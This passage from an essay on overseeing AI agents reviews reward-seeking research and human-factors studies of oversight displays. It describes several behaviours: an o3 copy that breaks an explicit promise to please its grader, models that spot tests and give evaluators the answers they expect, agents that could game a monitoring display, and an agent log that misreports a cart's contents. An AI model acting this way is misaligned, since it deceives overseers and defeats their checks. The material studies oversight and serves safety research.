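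Researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from late in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as rewarding finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

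The copy that had learnt that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model appears to have become more sensitive to the grader during training. Someone who had seen only the copy that broke its promise 9 per cent of the time might well have called the model honest.

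The researchers checked their method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the models that companies use.

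Most overseers could not repeat this test, because it requires retraining the model. They could instead run the agent twice on a copy of the records system, telling it in the first run that the company will compare every record and in the second that the company will check only the counts. More careful work in the first run would suggest that the agent's care depends on what it expects to be checked. Equal work in both would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

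The overseer may not always need to know an agent's goal, because the readings start to differ once two possible goals call for different actions. That is soon enough if the company can still repair the damage. For example, if an agent stops loading difficult records, the gap appears within minutes and the old database still holds the originals. If the agent instead sends 10,000 customers' addresses to an outside server, the display may show the connection just as quickly, but the company can't get the addresses back. To prevent harm that happens in one step, the company needs a barrier, such as a firewall that blocks the connection.

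The display itself could also become the agent's target. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so an agent that pursues its grader's approval might work towards whatever the display measures and neglect what it doesn't. This is a reason to hide some checks from the agent, such as the random sample of records. It also seems unwise to train an agent on the same readings that people use to oversee it, given what happened to the written reasoning in Google's run.

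### What interpretability can add

Mechanistic interpretability might be able to distinguish two agents that have behaved alike, because their internal computations could still differ. Højmark and colleagues review recent evidence from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes. It found these signs even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it, so an overseer could not have detected them by reading the text.

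Researchers studied Claude Fable 5 using probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers. The probes showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from tasks that were hard to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers altered the internal pattern associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, so the pattern probably influenced what the model did rather than merely correlating with it.

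However, an agent can know about a grader without aiming to please it, just as a conscientious employee knows that the work will be inspected. The internal evidence therefore has to be combined with evidence about behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in a way that requires both. A probe also detects only the pattern it was trained on, so a probe that detects nothing doesn't rule out some other aim. The UK AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

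False alarms could be a serious problem even with an accurate probe. Suppose one migration in 1,000 involves an agent with a misdirected goal, and a probe detects 90 per cent of these but gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of normal migrations. In 1,000 migrations, it would produce on average about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. About one alarm in 23 would be real, so a company that stopped the agent at every alarm would mostly interrupt good work.

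An alarm like that could still help the overseer decide where to look, if the model's developer shared it. If the alarm came while the agent was loading customer accounts, the company could compare every record in that table instead of a sample. The comparison would show whether the balances were right, but not what the agent had been aiming for.

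## Experiments on displays for automation and AI agents

Accurate readings are useful only if they lead overseers to better judgements. The fourth premise is that an ecological display would help overseers judge agents better than their current traces, plan panes and stop buttons do. Two lines of research are relevant, one on operators using displays that show what conventional automation is doing, and the other on people checking work that AI systems have already done.

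### What operators lose as automation does more

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives some support to Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves operators poorly prepared to take over. Each experiment compared designs with more and less automation. The analysts ranked each experiment's designs by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 while the automation worked, so more automation usually meant better results. It was −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the work by hand.

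The loss seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments where it did, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second average came from only two experiments. An AI agent is well past this point because it chooses most of its own actions.

Human-factors researchers later suggested that displays inspired by ecological interface design could reduce or even remove this loss. Operators may cope badly with a breakdown partly because they have lost track of the process, and such a display would help them follow it. But the suggestion relies partly on the Halden experiment, so it adds little new evidence. The 2014 analysts had also checked whether the type of display made a difference across their experiments and found no pattern, though they had too few experiments to rule one out.

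Experts may not suffer the loss at all. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence weak for complex work, so they tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator and reported that the trade-off was absent. In a separate commentary, they doubt that it is practical to predict from experimental data how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three tested experts. A developer overseeing an agent is somewhere between the two groups, because they know the work well but may have little practice supervising a machine that does it.

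### Looking into the automation or at the work

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish two opposite meanings of "transparency". It can mean that operators see into the automation, because a display shows its goals, activities and inner workings, or that they see through it, because the automation is so unobtrusive that they seem to be dealing directly with the work. A trace is for seeing into an agent. An ecological display of the customer records is closer to the second meaning, since it shows the records but not the agent's reasoning.

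Seeing through automation can be dangerous if people forget it is there. Boeing intentionally made MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX airliner, invisible to pilots. Skraaning and colleagues treat the aircraft's fatal accidents as a failure of transparency design. A work domain display for overseers should therefore still mark which functions the agent performs, as the shading in the migration model does.

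*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether licensed crews in a nuclear simulator benefit from seeing what automation is doing. Crews benefited in the first two, where the displays showed the activity of local automation such as controllers and interlocks. No benefit appeared in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own separate displays. The third experiment does not show whether the kind of automation or the separate displays made the difference, but an AI agent working through a plan has more in common with the procedure automation than with an interlock. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents.

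Support is also mixed for Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, the leading scheme for seeing into automation. Under this scheme, designers show the automation's purpose, its reasoning and its expected results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on it up to 2020 and found that performance only sometimes improved as predicted. Effects on operators' awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put different information at the same level of the scheme, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

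Results are better for automation that gives advice, which a person then accepts or rejects. The newest systematic review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024). According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, that review and an earlier one both concluded that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. The same article describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and also improved situation awareness.

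Rajabiyazdi reached a more cautious conclusion from a meta-analysis of ten studies, which did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. This isn't evidence that transparency has no benefit, and the two analyses may have covered different kinds of display. Sargent and colleagues' definition of transparency included the raw data behind the automation's advice, its confidence in its judgement, and instructions about how its algorithm works. The raw data may be facts about the work itself, so some transparency experiments have probably tested something close to a work domain display.

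In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, people used automated advice more accurately and decided faster when they had more information about the basis for it. Telling them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy. This result counts against relying on displays of an agent's uncertainty, which Simões-Marques proposed including in an ecological display for agents.

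Ecological displays have helped people find out what is wrong. Air traffic controllers used them to trace the faulty data behind automated advice, and Halden's turbine operators handled unfamiliar disturbances better with them before any alarm. The evidence for showing the work domain is therefore best for this kind of diagnosis, while showing the automation's reasoning has the best support when someone has to accept or reject a recommendation. Overseeing an agent can involve both tasks, but the person usually has hours of completed actions to review rather than one recommendation.

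### What people miss in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and manage files. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs to do at the same time. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetiser from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. The interface showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

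Participants could correct the agent as it worked, but one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe files and ten of twelve aquarium calculations still had errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. An error in the price is small on the screen, but the calculation multiplies it. If the estimate for the five-year-old is $5 too low, the saving over four visits is $20 too low.

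The failed pizza order illustrates why an overseer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had only two. Comparing the log with the cart would have taken a few seconds.

Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but they found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to. Some noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. An outside observer would count the missing recipe as an error, but this participant did not, so a display can't always show whether the work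 is acceptable.

### Three ways to summarise the work

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues manually created three shorter displays of finished runs. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, saw the agent's answer to a question and judged whether it was correct. They could also consult the full trace.

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
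- The **citation** display described the answer and the process in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
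| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display had its own set of three tasks, so the specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier to judge. But participants' explanations suggest that the displays mattered too. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, though an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out badly. The flowchart drew attention to the process.

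The specification is the closest of the three to an ecological display. Its requirements hold whatever steps the agent takes, like the constraints in a work domain model. For example, anyone who wants the price of a Friday train needs results for Friday, however the agent searches. One participant preferred the specification because only it showed what the agent couldn't find. But participants found it hard to relate the list to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. This is a reason to connect an ecological display to the trace rather than replace the trace with it.

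### A faster display that left people overconfident

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Selecting a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. The researchers varied which display and tasks came first.

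Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, with two rejected using the ordinary trace and none using the new display.

The new display may have saved time. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary trace. With a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, the standardised difference is 0.67, or 0.65 after a correction for small samples, which counts as a medium effect. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a large saving to a slight loss of time. Across all judgements, the new display was only 12 seconds faster on average (221 seconds against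 233).

The clearest change was in confidence, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

| Participant's judgement | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 1.50 | No cases |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one. An organisation could have used that difference, for example by asking a colleague to check any answer accepted with a confidence rating below 4. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident, so confidence no longer helped to identify wrong answers. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers was the only effect in the study whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. With 12 participants,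 the exact effect sizes are unreliable, but the pattern is worrying because overseers most need to hesitate when an answer is wrong.

### Ticks that came from the agent

The researchers based the ticks on the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display gave it a green tick. The new display therefore made the agent's self-report look like an independent check. One participant was suspicious of this and said the tick made the system seem completely certain.

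This makes the study a poor test of an ecological display, which would take its readings from the work, for example by counting the items in the cart in the pizza order. None of the experiments described here compared an ecological display with a trace or a summary for people overseeing AI agents. The proposals to use such displays for AI are also untested, so there is no direct evidence for or against the fourth premise.

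In the study, nine of the 12 participants checked the agent's arithmetic, and four checked whether its screenshots matched its text. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that participants often checked parts like these, which were easy to verify, while missing an error elsewhere. An ecological display could lead to the same problem, because it also makes some parts of the work much easier to check than others. In the aquarium job, it could show that the agent had correctly multiplied the ticket prices by four and subtracted the cost of the passes, even though one of those prices was a guess. To avoid this, the display would have to show the source of each price and leave a blank where the agent had found none.

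### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a system's work when one should have rejected it. A display can increase overreliance while improving people's overall accuracy. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. With the old display, the overseer accepts 64 of the good results and rejects 10 of the bad ones, for 74 correct judgements. With the new display, they accept 76 of the good results but reject only 6 of the bad ones, for 82 correct judgements. However, they now accept 14 bad results instead of 10. The new display is therefore worse for a job where accepting a bad result does far more harm than the delay from rejecting a good one.

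Research on automated advice suggests that this could happen in practice. In Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis, transparency improved people's accuracy and also made them depend more on the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people became better at telling good advice from bad, but warned that transparency can also make them more inclined to agree. An experiment should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, because a single accuracy score would hide the difference.

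A display that makes people depend more on an agent can be an improvement if the agent is usually right, because someone who rejects half of its good work is wasting time. In the third study, participants using the new display rejected no correct answers. They were also slightly less confident when they accepted correct ones, so the ticks did not simply make them more confident about everything.

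The problem could be worse in ordinary use. Half of the agent's answers in the third study were wrong, and participants knew their task was to judge them. A developer whose agent fails once in 50 jobs will see many correct displays before a misleading one. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent and the failures are harder to notice.

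*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) tested feedback intended to bring people's trust into line with the automation's performance. The feedback did not make people use the advice more accurately, but greater transparency did. Involving people earlier, while an agent is planning, may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which this did not lead users to trust the agent appropriately.

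Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing methods that make people think before they see or accept an answer. For example, the migration display could require the overseer to open three records from the new database before it shows that the totals match. This would take a minute or two and might catch a fault that doesn't show in the totals, but people could also start doing it without thinking.

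### The limits of time and authority

People may also fail because they don't have enough time to do what they think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* with 12 psychologists and computer scientists experienced in grading students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

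Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient and said that checking everything was unachievable. Participants felt unsupported, and some felt bored or useless. One knew that the job was to oversee the AI but fell back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

When the groups designed their own displays, they all added ways to sort or group the answers so that an overseer could concentrate on a few. Some wanted to find the answers the AI was least certain about. One group wanted to check students who had only just failed, because an error there would do the most harm. Two groups left out "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers because these would encourage people to grade everything again.

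Faas and colleagues did not measure how many grading errors participants found, and their AI system graded answers rather than working through a long task. But the temptation to repeat the work also appeared in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, where many participants did the task themselves in the browser. People can do that when a task takes a few minutes, but not when it is a migration of 1.2 million records, so the overseer has to choose what to inspect. An ecological display might help most with that choice, by pointing the overseer to the table that doesn't balance.

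Passi and Singh argue more broadly that organisations often treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving that person the time, authority or resources to do the job. The user then takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its logins, demand a new run or challenge its result, and make this part of someone's job instead of adding it to a full workload.

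Without these arrangements, a better display could make little difference. Suppose the overseer of the migration finds the missing batch at hour 4 but has to wait two hours for a manager who can pause the agent. At 175,000 accepted records an hour, the agent will load another 350,000 records with the same faulty program. A display that revealed the missing batch ten minutes sooner would reduce the delay from two hours and ten minutes to two hours.

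Passi and Singh base their argument on fieldwork and interviews, and they did not test whether extra time or authority helps people catch more errors. The third study gives some reason to doubt that time alone is the problem. Participants who accepted a wrong answer took about 252 seconds with the ordinary trace and 234 seconds with the new display, so on average they stopped at least 48 seconds before the five-minute limit. They also had all the authority they needed, since they only had to answer "No". They stopped looking because they thought the answer was right. The limit may still have hurried them, and someone with a full day's work might have stopped sooner.

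An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people either a trace or an ecological display built from independent readings, and either five or 30 minutes to judge the same agent's work. If the extra time helped equally with both displays and the choice of display made no difference, the result would support Passi and Singh's emphasis on working conditions. If people with the trace still accepted errors after 30 minutes that people with the ecological display caught in five, the result would support the explanation based on the display. The experiment would need many more than 12 participants, and it should include faults that the display's designer had not known about.
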